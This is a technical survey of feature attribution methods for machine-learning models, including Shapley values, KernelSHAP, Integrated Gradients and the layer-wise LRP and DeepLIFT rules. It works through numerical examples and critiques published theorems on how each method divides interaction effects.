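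The Shapley value can also be derived without assuming linearity. Lundberg and Lee argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that it is the only additive explanation with three properties, which *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the same as completeness, and missingness means that absent variables get a score of zero. Consistency means that a variable's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the variable's effect is at least as large as before in every combination of the other variables. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that a similar condition can replace linearity in Shapley's theorem.

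The equal-split rule violates consistency. For 2·x1 + x2 at (1,1), with baseline (0,0), it gives each variable 1.5. If the second term shrinks to 0.5·x2, it gives each variable 1.25, so x1's score falls even though its effect is still 2 in every combination. A critic who rejects linearity but keeps symmetry and completeness must also give up consistency, which is harder to justify.

The objection to equal division is stronger. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of d independent variables that each average zero in the data. The output averages zero whenever any variable is absent, so each variable scores f(x)/d, whatever its value. For x1·x2 at (10, 0.1), each variable scores one half, although x1 is a hundred times larger. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at (2,2), with the baseline (0,0), where the Shapley value again divides the output equally. They consider this intuitively wrong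 and prefer Integrated Gradients, which credits x1 with 100/101 of the output.

The first example is partly an objection to the choice of baseline. With a baseline of zero, the two factors are equally necessary, because resetting either one makes the product zero. The intuition that 10 matters more than 0.1 depends on taking 1 as the neutral value of a factor. With the baseline (1,1), the Shapley scores are 4.95 for x1 and −4.95 for x2, which fits because x1 multiplies the output by ten and x2 divides it by ten.

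In the second example, the game leaves out the exponent, just as it leaves out the square in the running example, so nothing in it distinguishes the two variables. Dividing the credit equally is reasonable for a user who cares only whether each variable is present or absent, but not for one who wants the attribution to reflect the exponent.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the scores are a poor guide to action. Their example is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² for a person with x = 1, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population. The average output is 0 and the person's output is 2, so x scores 2. The person might conclude that raising x further would help, but the output is already at its maximum. This is a fair warning to users, but it does not bear on Shapley's axioms, because with only one variable, every method that satisfies completeness must give it the whole difference of 2.

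Three papers from 2023 compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values while relevant ones score zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no variables.

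The Shapley value can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. An example is the function "x1 or x2" at the input (1,0), with the output averaged over 0 and 1 for each absent variable. Here x2 is irrelevant because x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 and x2 = 0 does not. The average output is 3/4 with neither variable known, 1 with x1 known and 1/2 with only x2 known. The Shapley scores are therefore 3/8 for x1 and −1/8 for x2. The negative score comes entirely from the order in which x2 is added first, which lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2.

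*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some combinations should not count when scoring a feature. That follows only if the user wants to know which features guarantee the prediction. If the user wants to know how each value shifts the expected output, −1/8 is a sensible answer. Occlusion does not solve the problem in general either. It gives x2 zero in this case, but it also gives both variables zero at (1,1), where either one alone guarantees the output and both are relevant.

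### KernelSHAP: the Shapley value as a regression

Computing all 2ⁿ outputs is impossible for most models, so users estimate Shapley values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee introduced one of the most widely used methods, KernelSHAP, which turns the calculation into a regression. It fits an additive model to the game, with a constant a_0 and one coefficient a_i for each variable. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors between the additive model's predictions and the actual outputs on masked inputs. An input with s variables kept has the weight

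(n − 1) / [ C(n,s)·s·(n − s) ],

where C(n,s) is the number of sets of size s. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n. As Sarpong and Commey explain, KernelSHAP handles these two cases as exact constraints: a_0 must equal the baseline output, and all the coefficients together must add up to the full output. The second constraint is completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with all masked inputs included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

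LIME's regression uses different weights from KernelSHAP's and does not guarantee completeness. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to inputs that keep very few or nearly all of the variables. With ten variables, an input that keeps one or nine has 70 times the weight of an input that keeps five.

With three variables, the six partly masked inputs all have the same weight. In the running example, the best fit has coefficients 5, 3 and 3, but it is off by 3 on four of the six inputs. For example, it predicts 5 instead of 2 when only variable 1 is present. These errors occur because an additive model cannot reproduce an interaction. The Shapley values are the best additive summary of the game under these weights, even when every additive summary is poor.

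These errors also make the estimates depend on the sample. If KernelSHAP is fitted to the two constraints and only the three inputs that keep a single variable, its estimates are (4, 2, 5). If it is fitted to the three inputs that keep two variables instead, they are (6, 4, 1). Using both groups gives the correct values, (5, 3, 3).

Practitioners often take advantage of this by sampling in pairs, evaluating the complement N∖S whenever they evaluate a set S. Suppose two variables have an interaction dividend and only one of them is in S. The output with only S kept includes none of that dividend, while removing S from the full input removes all of it. The average of these two measurements gives S half the dividend, which is the Shapley share of the variable in S. If three variables interact and one is in S, the average still gives one half, but the correct share is one third. Paired sampling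 therefore works exactly for games without interactions of more than two variables, and only approximately for others.

### PolySHAP: adding interactions to the regression

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, reduce the sampling error by fitting a model that can represent interactions. They choose a collection of sets, and for each set T they add a term that equals its coefficient b_T when all the variables of T are present and zero otherwise. The weights and constraints remain those of KernelSHAP. After the fit, PolySHAP divides each interaction coefficient equally among its members:

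a_i = b_i + Σ_{T∋i} b_T/|T|.

PolySHAP still outputs one score per variable as an estimate of the Shapley value, so it improves the estimate but does not resolve any of the objections to the axioms.

In the running example, suppose we add a term for the pair {1,2} and again sample only the three inputs that keep a single variable. The fit gives coefficients of 2, 0 and 3 for the single variables. The total must be 11, so the pair's coefficient is 6. Dividing it equally between variables 1 and 2 gives (5, 3, 3), the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP gave (4, 2, 5) from the same outputs. The result depends on which pair we include. A term for {1,3} instead of {1,2} would also have a coefficient of 6, but the attributions would be (5, 0, 6).

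Fumagalli and colleagues prove that PolySHAP returns the exact Shapley values when all masked inputs are included, whichever interaction terms the user selects. With the wrong pair {1,3}, the full fit has coefficients of 3.5, 3 and 1.5 for the single variables and 3 for the pair, and these again combine to (5, 3, 3). But the dividend of {1,3} is 0, not 3. The fitted coefficients therefore do not, in general, measure the model's interaction effects, because a term can absorb effects that the regression cannot otherwise represent.

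Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on 15 games built from tabular, image, language and synthetic tasks, with 8 to 101 variables. They compared the estimates for 30 randomly selected instances with the true Shapley values. Under ordinary sampling, adding terms for pairs of variables made the estimates more accurate, and adding terms for triples improved them further when there were enough samples to fit all the terms.

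Paired sampling removed the advantage of the pairwise terms. The paper proves that KernelSHAP with paired samples gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairwise terms, as long as the sample is large enough to determine those terms. This holds for every game, including those where interactions of three or more variables make both estimates inexact. KernelSHAP can also run on far fewer samples, so PolySHAP is worth using only when it includes terms for those larger interactions.

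The number of such terms grows quickly, from 560 possible triples for 16 variables to 166,650 for 101. In the tests with 60 or more variables, the regression could include only a small fraction of the triples, and the gains over paired KernelSHAP were smaller. The only other estimator in the comparison that performed comparably approximates the game with decision trees. Fumagalli and colleagues note that it had an advantage on the tabular tasks, where the models being explained were built from trees.

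## Methods that use gradients

Gradient methods use the slopes of the output, so they can distinguish 6·x1²·x2 from 6·x1·x2 in the running example, which occlusion and the Shapley value cannot. Standard software computes these slopes for all variables in one backward pass through the network. The fourteen methods that Deng and colleagues set out to unify include four gradient methods: Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and Grad-CAM.

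### Gradient×Input

Gradient×Input multiplies each variable's value by the slope of the output with respect to it:

a_i = x_i · ∂f(x)/∂x_i.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the idea to linear models, where practitioners routinely inspect each coefficient times its feature value. In a deep network, the gradient replaces the coefficient. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) shows that occlusion, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients all return the exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero baseline.

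In the running example, the slopes at (1,1,1) are 14, 6 and 3, and every variable equals 1. The scores are therefore (14, 6, 3), which add up to 23, although the output rises by only 11.

Scoring a variable by multiplying its slope by its input value implicitly uses zero as the baseline. Suppose a model computes 2·x from a temperature x in degrees Celsius. At 20 degrees, the output and the score are both 40. If the same model takes its input in Fahrenheit, the slope is 10/9 and the input is 68, so the score becomes about 76 while the output stays at 40. Multiplying the slope by the distance from a stated baseline, x_i − b_i, solves this problem. With the freezing point as the baseline, the score is 40 on both scales.

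Multiplying each variable's change by its slope can still overcount the total change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the unit price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, which add up to 130.5 rather than 86.

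These are also the Occlusion-1 scores. For instance, resetting the amount to 4 lowers spending by 18. Gradient×Input and Occlusion-1 give the same scores whenever the output is linear in each variable separately, because the slope is then constant back to the baseline. In the running example, they agree on variables 2 and 3. The output curves in variable 1, so Gradient×Input gives 14 and Occlusion-1 gives 8.

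### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

a_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t·(x − b))/∂x_i dt.

For a photograph and a black baseline, the points on this line are dimmed copies of the photograph. In the running example, the point at fraction t is (t,t,t), where the slopes are 2 + 12t², 6t² and 3. Their averages between t = 0 and t = 1 are 6, 2 and 3, so the scores are (6, 2, 3). They add up to 11, as completeness requires. As t grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the slopes, each times its variable's distance from the baseline. Integrating that rate gives the total change, which is therefore the sum of the scores.

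Variable 1 receives its own 2 units and 4 of the 6 units that it produces with variable 2. The general rule behind this division into 4 and 2 uses three quantities: the value I of a Taylor term at the input, the degree κ_i of variable i in that term, and the sum d of all the degrees.

1. At the input, the term's slope with respect to x_i, times x_i − b_i, is κ_i·I by the power rule.
2. At fraction t along the line, every distance from the baseline is t times as long, so the slope is t^(d−1) times as large.
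3. The average of t^(d−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/d.

The variable's share of the term is therefore

(κ_i / d) · I.

IG attributes a term with only one variable entirely to that variable, since κ_i = d. It divides every other term among its variables in proportion to their exponents, so at (2,2) x1 receives 100/101 of x1¹⁰⁰·x2, whereas the Shapley value gives it half. The division reflects how sensitive the output is to each variable, since raising x1 by 1% increases the output by 170% and raising x2 by 1% increases it by 1%.

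Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to check the sum and add points if it is too far from the correct total. In the running example, 20 points ending at the input give scores that add up to about 11.46, which is 4% too high. A single point at the input gives a sum of 23. When the baseline is zero, this one-step version of IG is the same as Gradient×Input.

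### Two models with the same game

Two models can have the same game but different IG scores. At the input (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), both x1·x2 and x1²·x2 output 1 if both variables are present and 0 otherwise. They therefore have the same game, dividends and Shapley values. But IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for the first model and (2/3, 1/3) for the second, because it uses gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, where the models differ. Halfway along this line, at (1/2, 1/2), the first outputs 1/4 and the second 1/8.

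Therefore, no fixed set of allocation weights on the dividends can reproduce IG, and for some models no weights work at all. For x1²·x2 − x1·x2 at (1,1), every dividend is zero, so any weighted sum of them is also zero, but IG gives x1 a score of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 and x2 a score of −1/6. Deng and colleagues define IG's weight on a dividend as the amount credited from its Taylor terms divided by the dividend, which is undefined here because the dividend is zero. Their more detailed formula avoids this problem by splitting each Taylor term separately.

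The Taylor terms determine IG wherever the series converges. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only attribution method on analytic functions that is linear, divides every product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents, and satisfies a continuity condition. The condition requires the scores of Taylor polynomials of increasing degree to approach the scores of the function. A linear method that satisfies this condition is therefore determined by how it divides each product of powers.

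IG needs only slopes along the line, not a Taylor series. It gives (1, 0) for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), although that function has a kink at the baseline. It fails if the whole line runs along a kink, as it does for max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that IG is undefined. Moving the input slightly off that line makes IG defined but unstable. x2 receives all the attribution at (1, 1.001), and x1 receives all of it at (1.001, 1). The Shapley values of both variables stay close to one half at all three points.

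### The Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced IG's formula in 1974 for games with infinitely many players, and economists adopted it as a rule for sharing costs. Under this rule, each participant pays its demand times the average marginal cost, taken as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final sizes.

Suppose one department orders 1 unit of a good and another orders 2, and the total cost is the cube of the total number of units, so the 3 units cost 27. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, the departments pay 9 and 18, or 9 per unit. Under the Shapley value, each department pays what its own order would cost alone, 1 and 8, plus half of the remaining 18. The smaller buyer therefore pays 10, or 10 per unit, and the larger pays 17, or 8.5 per unit.

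An equal price per unit is close to the rule's defining property. Sun and Sundararajan cite a theorem that only the Aumann–Shapley rule has all of these properties:

- It is additive.
- It charges nothing to participants who do not affect the cost.
- It does not depend on the units of measurement.
- It charges in proportion to demand whenever the cost depends only on total demand.

The last property also applies to neural networks. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, so its output depends only on that sum. With a zero baseline, IG divides the change in the neuron's output among the inputs in proportion to what each adds to the sum, w_i·x_i. This is a good argument for IG if a unit of the sum counts the same whichever input it came from.

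The rule is related to the Shapley value through its "infinitely many players". If we divide each variable's change into many small steps, treat each step as a player, and add the steps in random order, then about half of each variable's steps will have been added when half of all the steps have. With enough steps, almost every order therefore stays close to the straight line that IG follows. Sun and Sundararajan observed this in 2011, and *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) turned it into a method that divides each interaction effect using m steps per variable.

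The running example shows the transition exactly. Each of variable 2's steps adds 6/m times the square of the fraction of variable 1 already in place. That fraction is equally likely to be 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, which makes variable 2's expected share of the 6 units

2 + 1/m.

One step gives 3, the Shapley share. Two steps give 2.5, ten give 2.1, and the limit is IG's 2.

Belahcen and Mussard argue that finer steps are more accurate. On x1·x2² + x3, their scores approach a "ground truth" that gives x1 one third of the interaction and x2 two thirds, while equal division gives each one half. But this ground truth is the Aumann–Shapley integral, so the experiment confirms that their method converges to IG and cannot show that IG's division is right. Their tests on real data are more useful for judging how often the choice matters. Finer steps changed the ranking of the features for 17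 of 138 loan applicants in a German credit dataset.

Belahcen and Mussard examined an interaction effect of 0.0103 among cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram reading in a heart disease model. Equal division gives cholesterol a score of +0.0034, while the finer steps give it −0.0044. They call the positive score a sign error with medical consequences. The negative score does contain extra information about how the model behaves at values between those of the two patients compared. However, the effect is tiny, and the convergence theorem covers only smooth models, as they acknowledge, whereas this model is built from decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds.

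### When Integrated Gradients equals the Shapley value

A function is multilinear if no variable has a degree above 1 in any term, as in 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2 + 3·x3. All variables in a term then have the same degree, so IG's rule divides the term equally among them, as the Shapley value does. This holds for any baseline, because a multilinear function remains multilinear when rewritten in terms of distances from another point. The two methods also still agree after adding functions of single variables, such as x1² or sin x2, because both attribute each of these entirely to its own variable.

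Sun and Sundararajan prove that IG and the Shapley value agree for every input and baseline if and only if the function is a sum of this kind. For the firm's spending, which is multilinear, both attribute about 8.6 of the rise of 86 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. The function x1²·x2² is not such a sum. Both methods divide it equally between the variables when the baseline is (0,0), but with the input (2,1) and the baseline (1,0), IG gives about (1.17, 2.83) and the Shapley value gives (1.5, 2.5).

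The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 how to obtain the Shapley value of any game from a multilinear function. With one number t_i between 0 and 1 for each variable, the function is

F(t) = Σ_S H(S) · Π_{i∈S} t_i.

When every t_i is 0 or 1, F equals the model's output on the corresponding masked input. For values in between, F is the average output when each variable i is present independently with probability t_i. Applying IG to F from all zeros to all ones splits each dividend equally among its variables, which gives the Shapley values. In the running example, F = 2·t1 + 6·t1·t2 + 3·t3, and the scores are (5, 3, 3).

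The Shapley value is therefore IG applied to a different function, and the two methods differ only in the function's values between the masked inputs. Halfway along the line, IG uses the network's output on a half-dimmed photograph, while the Shapley value uses the average output over photographs in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these partly masked photographs, which may be unlike anything in the training data, distort the scores, but do not test this.

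The Shapley value suits yes-or-no variables better than IG does, because IG uses values in between, and an applicant either has a checking account or does not. When a variable is categorical, Belahcen and Mussard avoid these impossible values by averaging the model's outputs at the variable's two end values. This is Owen's construction for that variable, so IG and the Shapley value become the same if all the variables are categorical.

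### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients draws many baselines from a probability distribution and averages the resulting IG scores:

a_i = E_b[ IG_i(x, b) ].

For x1·x2 at (3,2), IG gives (3, 3) with the baseline (0,0) and (3, 2) with the baseline (1,1). If the two baselines are equally likely, Expected Gradients gives (3, 2.5). These scores add up to 5.5, the output minus the average output at the baselines. Prediction Difference, which averages occlusion scores in the same way, gave (5, 4.5) for this case because it counts the interaction twice.

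With averaging, the scores depend on the distribution of baselines instead of on one arbitrary baseline. Deng and colleagues mention a normal distribution centred on the input as one possibility. For a linear model, this choice gives every variable a score of zero, because the baselines lie above and below the input equally often and the differences cancel. Drawing baselines from the training data avoids this problem, and the scores then reflect how the input differs from typical cases.

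### Whether Gradient×Input uses only independent effects

Deng and colleagues claim in their Theorem 2 that Gradient×Input credits each variable with just one Taylor term, the one with degree 1 in that variable and 0 in all the others. They classify this term as part of the variable's independent effect. In the running example, these terms are 2·x1 for variable 1, none for variable 2 and 3·x3 for variable 3, so the scores should be (2, 0, 3), but the actual scores are (14, 6, 3).

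The mismatch comes from the point around which the proof expands the function. It expands around the input and evaluates the series at zero:

f(0) = f(x) − Σ x_i · ∂f(x)/∂x_i + higher-order terms.

The first-order terms of the expansion around the input are the Gradient×Input scores with their signs reversed. But the proofs for occlusion, the Shapley value and IG use an expansion around the baseline, evaluated at the input. A first-order term in that expansion describes adding one variable while all the others are absent. When the expansion is around the input, the term describes starting to remove one variable while all the others are present, so it includes that variable's interactions with them.

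Comparing the methods requires using the same Taylor expansion for all of them. When the model's output is expanded around a zero baseline, Gradient×Input credits variable i with κ_i·I from each term, where κ_i is the variable's exponent in that term and I is the term's value. This follows from the power rule.

| Method | Variable i's share of a Taylor term that contains it | Scores in the running example | Sum |
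|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | κ_i | (14, 6, 3) | 23 |
| Occlusion-1 | 1 | (8, 6, 3) | 17 |
| Shapley value | 1/\|S\| | (5, 3, 3) | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | κ_i/d | (6, 2, 3) | 11 |

Deng and colleagues fault Gradient×Input for leaving out all terms above the first order. When terms are measured from the baseline, however, the method includes those terms and counts each one as many times as its degree. The term 6·x1²·x2 has degree 3, so its 6 units enter the scores three times, which accounts for the whole excess of 12.

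The paper's numerical check could not have revealed the problem. The formula for Gradient×Input in Theorem 2 is x_i·∂f(x)/∂x_i, which is also the definition of the method, so evaluating both at the input compares a quantity with itself. This is why the formula's error on the small sigmoid networks was exactly zero, while the formulas for the six other methods all had small errors.

There is an important class of networks on which Gradient×Input does not overcount at all. Consider a network of linear layers and ReLUs without bias terms, the constants that a layer usually adds to its weighted sums. Multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every weighted sum in the network by t. None of the sums changes sign, so the same ReLUs stay active, and the output is also multiplied by t:

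f(t·x) = t·f(x).

The network is therefore linear along the line from zero to the input, so its gradient is constant there. The average gradient along this line equals the gradient at the input, so Gradient×Input equals IG with a zero baseline and satisfies completeness.

For positive inputs, min(x1, x2) is such a network, because it equals ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1,3), both methods give (1, 0). Both independent effects are zero, so x1's entire score comes from the interaction effect. This example contradicts the claim about independent effects and does not use a Taylor series.

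A single bias term can make IG and Gradient×Input give different results. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a zero baseline, IG gives 1 and Gradient×Input gives 0. Most networks in use have biases or similar constants, so the two methods generally can't be expected to agree.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores locations in a convolutional layer inside an image network. Such a layer produces K feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each location. With A^k_ij for the value of map k at location (i,j), the score is

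a_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij ),

where α_k is the slope of the output with respect to map k, averaged over all its locations. The final ReLU discards negative scores.

Deng and colleagues analyse the score before this ReLU and conclude that Grad-CAM works like Gradient×Input with hidden neurons as the variables. The match is exact if the network is replaced by a linear function in which every location of a map has the same slope. In the network itself, the slopes can vary. Suppose the only map has two locations, with values 4 and 1, and the output is their product. The slopes are 1 and 4, so Gradient×Input gives each location 4. Grad-CAM uses the average slope, 2.5, and gives 10 and 2.5.

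The two methods agree if the rest of the network only averages each map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, because the slopes are then equal. Otherwise, the "independent effect" that Grad-CAM reports describes the stand-in, not the network. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude Grad-CAM from their framework because the method has no baseline input.

### Bright pixels

In the formula from Deng and colleagues, IG gives variable i a share κ_i/d of each Taylor term, where κ_i is the variable's degree in that term and d is the term's total degree. The share does not depend on brightness, so for x1·x2, pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.1 receive half each. The formula therefore does not support their claim that IG usually gives bright pixels a larger part of each interaction effect, which is their reason for suggesting that the Shapley value may suit image classification better.

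Brightness can still affect the division when several terms contain the same pixels. In the earlier example of (x1 + x2)³ at (1,2), the larger of the two interaction terms, 3·x1·x2², has a higher degree in x2 than in x1, so x2 receives 10 of the 18 units of interaction. The remark is therefore often right for functions of a weighted sum with positive weights, which are common in neural networks.

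For other functions, IG can attribute more of the output to the darker pixel. It attributes two thirds of x1²·x2 to x1 even if x1 is almost black, and all of min(x1, x2) to whichever pixel is darker.

IG always gives a score of zero to a pixel equal to its baseline value, because the formula multiplies by x_i − b_i. A black baseline therefore gives no credit to black pixels, even when they form the object, and a white baseline does the same to white pixels. The Shapley value has the same problem, because a pixel that already has its baseline value never changes the output of the game.

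## Methods that pass scores back through the layers

A layer-wise method divides each neuron's score among that neuron's inputs. One backward pass scores every variable, so these methods take about as much computation as a gradient. Six of the fourteen methods that Deng and colleagues analyse work this way: LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor, two versions of DeepLIFT, and Deep SHAP.

### Six rules for one neuron

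A neuron computes y = σ(z_1 + … + z_n + s), where z_i = W_i·x_i is the contribution of input i, s is the bias, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. The DeepLIFT rules and Deep SHAP compare the neuron with its state at the baseline, so they use the changes Δz_i and Δy. P and Q are the sums of the positive and the negative contributions (or of their changes, for DeepLIFT).

The last column applies each rule to a ReLU neuron with no bias, a zero baseline, and input contributions of 3, 1 and −1. The neuron's output is 3, and the score to be passed back is also 3.

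| Rule | Share passed to input i | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | z_i / (Σz + s ± ε) | (3, 1, −1) |
| LRP-αβ | α·z_i/P if z_i is positive, β·z_i/Q if negative | (4.5, 1.5, −3) |
| Deep Taylor | z_i/P if z_i is positive, 0 if negative | (2.25, 0.75, 0) |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | Δz_i / ΣΔz | (3, 1, −1) |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | (Δz_i/P)·(Δy⁺/Δy) if Δz_i is positive, (Δz_i/Q)·(Δy⁻/Δy) if negative | (2.63, 0.88, −0.5) |
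| Deep SHAP | Shapley value of input i for this neuron, divided by Δy | (2.83, 0.83, −0.67) |

In LRP-ε, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero and has the same sign as the sum it is added to. The example for LRP-αβ uses α = 2 and β = −1. The two constants must add up to 1, or the total score changes as it passes back through the layers. Deep Taylor is the case where α = 1 and β = 0.

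RevealCancel first treats the positive and the negative contributions as two players and computes their Shapley values, Δy⁺ and Δy⁻. In the example, adding the positive contributions first raises the output from 0 to 4, and adding them last raises it from 0 to 3. Δy⁺ is the average of these two increases, 3.5, which leaves −0.5 for Δy⁻.

LRP and DeepLIFT compare each neuron with a different reference value. LRP treats zero as the neutral state of every neuron, while DeepLIFT runs the baseline input through the network and uses each neuron's resulting value. This changes the score for x in the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of x = 0. The hidden neuron is 1 at the baseline and 0 at the input. LRP gives x a score of zero because the neuron's value is zero, while DeepLIFT counts the neuron's drop from 1 to 0 and gives x the full output change of 1.

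*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT partly to handle such flat regions. It added the RevealCancel rule because the Rescale rule hides some interactions. For the ReLU network that computes min(x1, x2), Rescale gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 3), like IG, while RevealCancel gives (1/2, 1/2), like the Shapley value.

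Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the rules on simulated DNA, where one of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing two particular motifs. Gradient×Input, IG and Rescale occasionally missed one of the motifs. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer made the scores noisier, so they kept Rescale in the convolutional layers. Their choice of rule therefore depended on the layer and on what they already knew about the right answer.

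### Why LRP-ε reduces to Gradient×Input

For a ReLU network, LRP-ε approaches Gradient×Input as ε goes to zero. Suppose that each neuron j in some layer has the score x_j·g_j, where x_j is its value and g_j is the slope of the network's output with respect to it. This holds at the output, where the slope is 1. The step to the layer below has two cases:

1. If neuron j is active, its value equals the sum Σz + s inside the ReLU. The denominator of the LRP rule cancels x_j, and input i receives z_ij·g_j = x_i·W_ij·g_j.
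2. If neuron j is inactive, its value and score are both zero, so it passes nothing on. The gradient through it is also zero.

The total score input i receives is x_i times the sum of W_ij·g_j over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is the slope with respect to x_i, so each score is still a value times its slope, layer by layer down to the input variables.

The cancellation requires σ(z)/z to equal the slope of σ at z, which is true of ReLU but not of most activation functions. For a sigmoid at z = 2, the ratio is 0.44 and the slope is 0.10.

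Deng and colleagues use this equivalence in Theorem 10 to conclude that LRP-ε attributes to each variable only its first-order independent effect. The theorem therefore contains the same error as their account of Gradient×Input.

### Allocation weights within one layer

Theorems 11 to 15 treat a single neuron as the whole model and the layer below it as the input. The neuron's output therefore has its own Taylor terms and dividends in the variables of that layer. In the table, κ_i is the degree of variable i in a term, d is the term's total degree, and d_g is the total degree of the variables whose contributions have the same sign as variable i's.

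| Rule | Share of i's own independent effect | Share of an interaction term that contains i |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-αβ, positive i | α | α·κ_i/d_g |
| LRP-αβ, negative i | β | β·κ_i/d_g |
| Deep Taylor, positive i | 1 | κ_i/d_g |
| Deep Taylor, negative i | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 1 | κ_i/d |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 1 | κ_i/d_g if all signs agree, half of that if they are mixed |
| Deep SHAP | 1 | 1/\|S\| |

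The Rescale weights are those of IG, because the two methods divide the change in a single neuron's output in the same way.

LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor also give variables a share of effects they play no part in. Suppose a neuron squares the sum of its three inputs' contributions, which are 3, −1 and −1, so its output is 1. Deep Taylor passes the whole score of 1 to the first input, the only positive one. If we expand the square, the first input's own effect is 9, and its interactions with the other two are −6 each, for a total of −3. The other 4 included in its score comes from the negative inputs alone, with 1 from each by itself and 2 from their interaction.

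If a rule passes nothing to the negative inputs and still preserves the total, the effects of those inputs must end up in other inputs' scores. LRP-αβ shifts effects in both directions, because it divides one multiple of the whole output among the positive inputs and another among the negative inputs. Deng and colleagues describe the fault as a misallocation of interaction effects, but the terms in their proof also include the independent effects of single variables.

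The weight 1/|S| for Deep SHAP needs a qualification. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee build Deep SHAP from components whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a linear map, a max operation or an activation function with one input. An ordinary neuron is two such components, a weighted sum followed by an activation. The Shapley values of the sum are the changes Δz_i, and the activation's only input receives the full attribution. Combining the two steps gives the Rescale rule. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) use Rescale for the neural-network parts of their Deep SHAP in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*.

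For the neuron in the first table, this form of Deep SHAP returns (3, 1, −1), whereas the Shapley values are (2.83, 0.83, −0.67). Theorem 14 holds only if one treats the whole neuron as a single component, but computing exact Shapley values by enumeration generally takes too much computation for a neuron with hundreds of inputs.

Deep SHAP divides interactions equally at a max operation. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story in which three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, an amount set by the highest score. A gradient assigns all $5 to the first man. The Shapley value assigns the men $3, $2 and $0, which matched how the participants divided the money much better than the other methods in the comparison did.

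### Why the weights do not carry over to the whole network

Apart from Theorem 10, these results describe how a neuron's score passes to the layer directly below it. Applying the rule repeatedly through hidden layers can give the network's own inputs different weights from those for a single layer. If every layer passes on exactly what it receives, the final scores still add up to the right change in output.

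Consider y = (h1 + h2)², where h1 = x1² and h2 = x2, at (1,1) with a zero baseline. The output is 4. Rescale divides it equally between h1 and h2, because each contributes 1 to the sum. Each hidden variable depends on only one input, so the final scores are (2, 2).

Written in terms of the inputs, the same function is

y = x1⁴ + 2·x1²·x2 + x2².

Division by degree gives x1 its own 1 unit plus two thirds of the 2 units of interaction, or 7/3. It gives x2 the remaining 5/3. The one-layer formula for Rescale is correct, but it uses the degree of h1 in the interaction term, which is 1, while x1 has degree 2 in that term.

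IG on the whole function moves both inputs from 0 to 1 at the same speed, so halfway along the path the hidden variables are at (1/4, 1/2). IG on the last layer alone would put them at (1/2, 1/2). Rescale's scores of (2, 2) equal the Shapley values only because the outer function is a square. With a cube and the inputs (1, 2), Rescale gives (9, 18), while the Shapley values are (10, 17).

Deep SHAP has the same difficulty even if every component uses exact Shapley values. Let y = h1·h2, with h1 = x1·x2 and h2 = x1, again at (1,1) with a zero baseline. The product h1·h2 assigns 1/2 to each hidden variable. The 1/2 at h1 is split equally between x1 and x2, and the 1/2 at h2 goes entirely to x1. The totals are therefore 3/4 for x1 and 1/4 for x2, whereas the exact Shapley values of y are 1/2 each.

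| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 |

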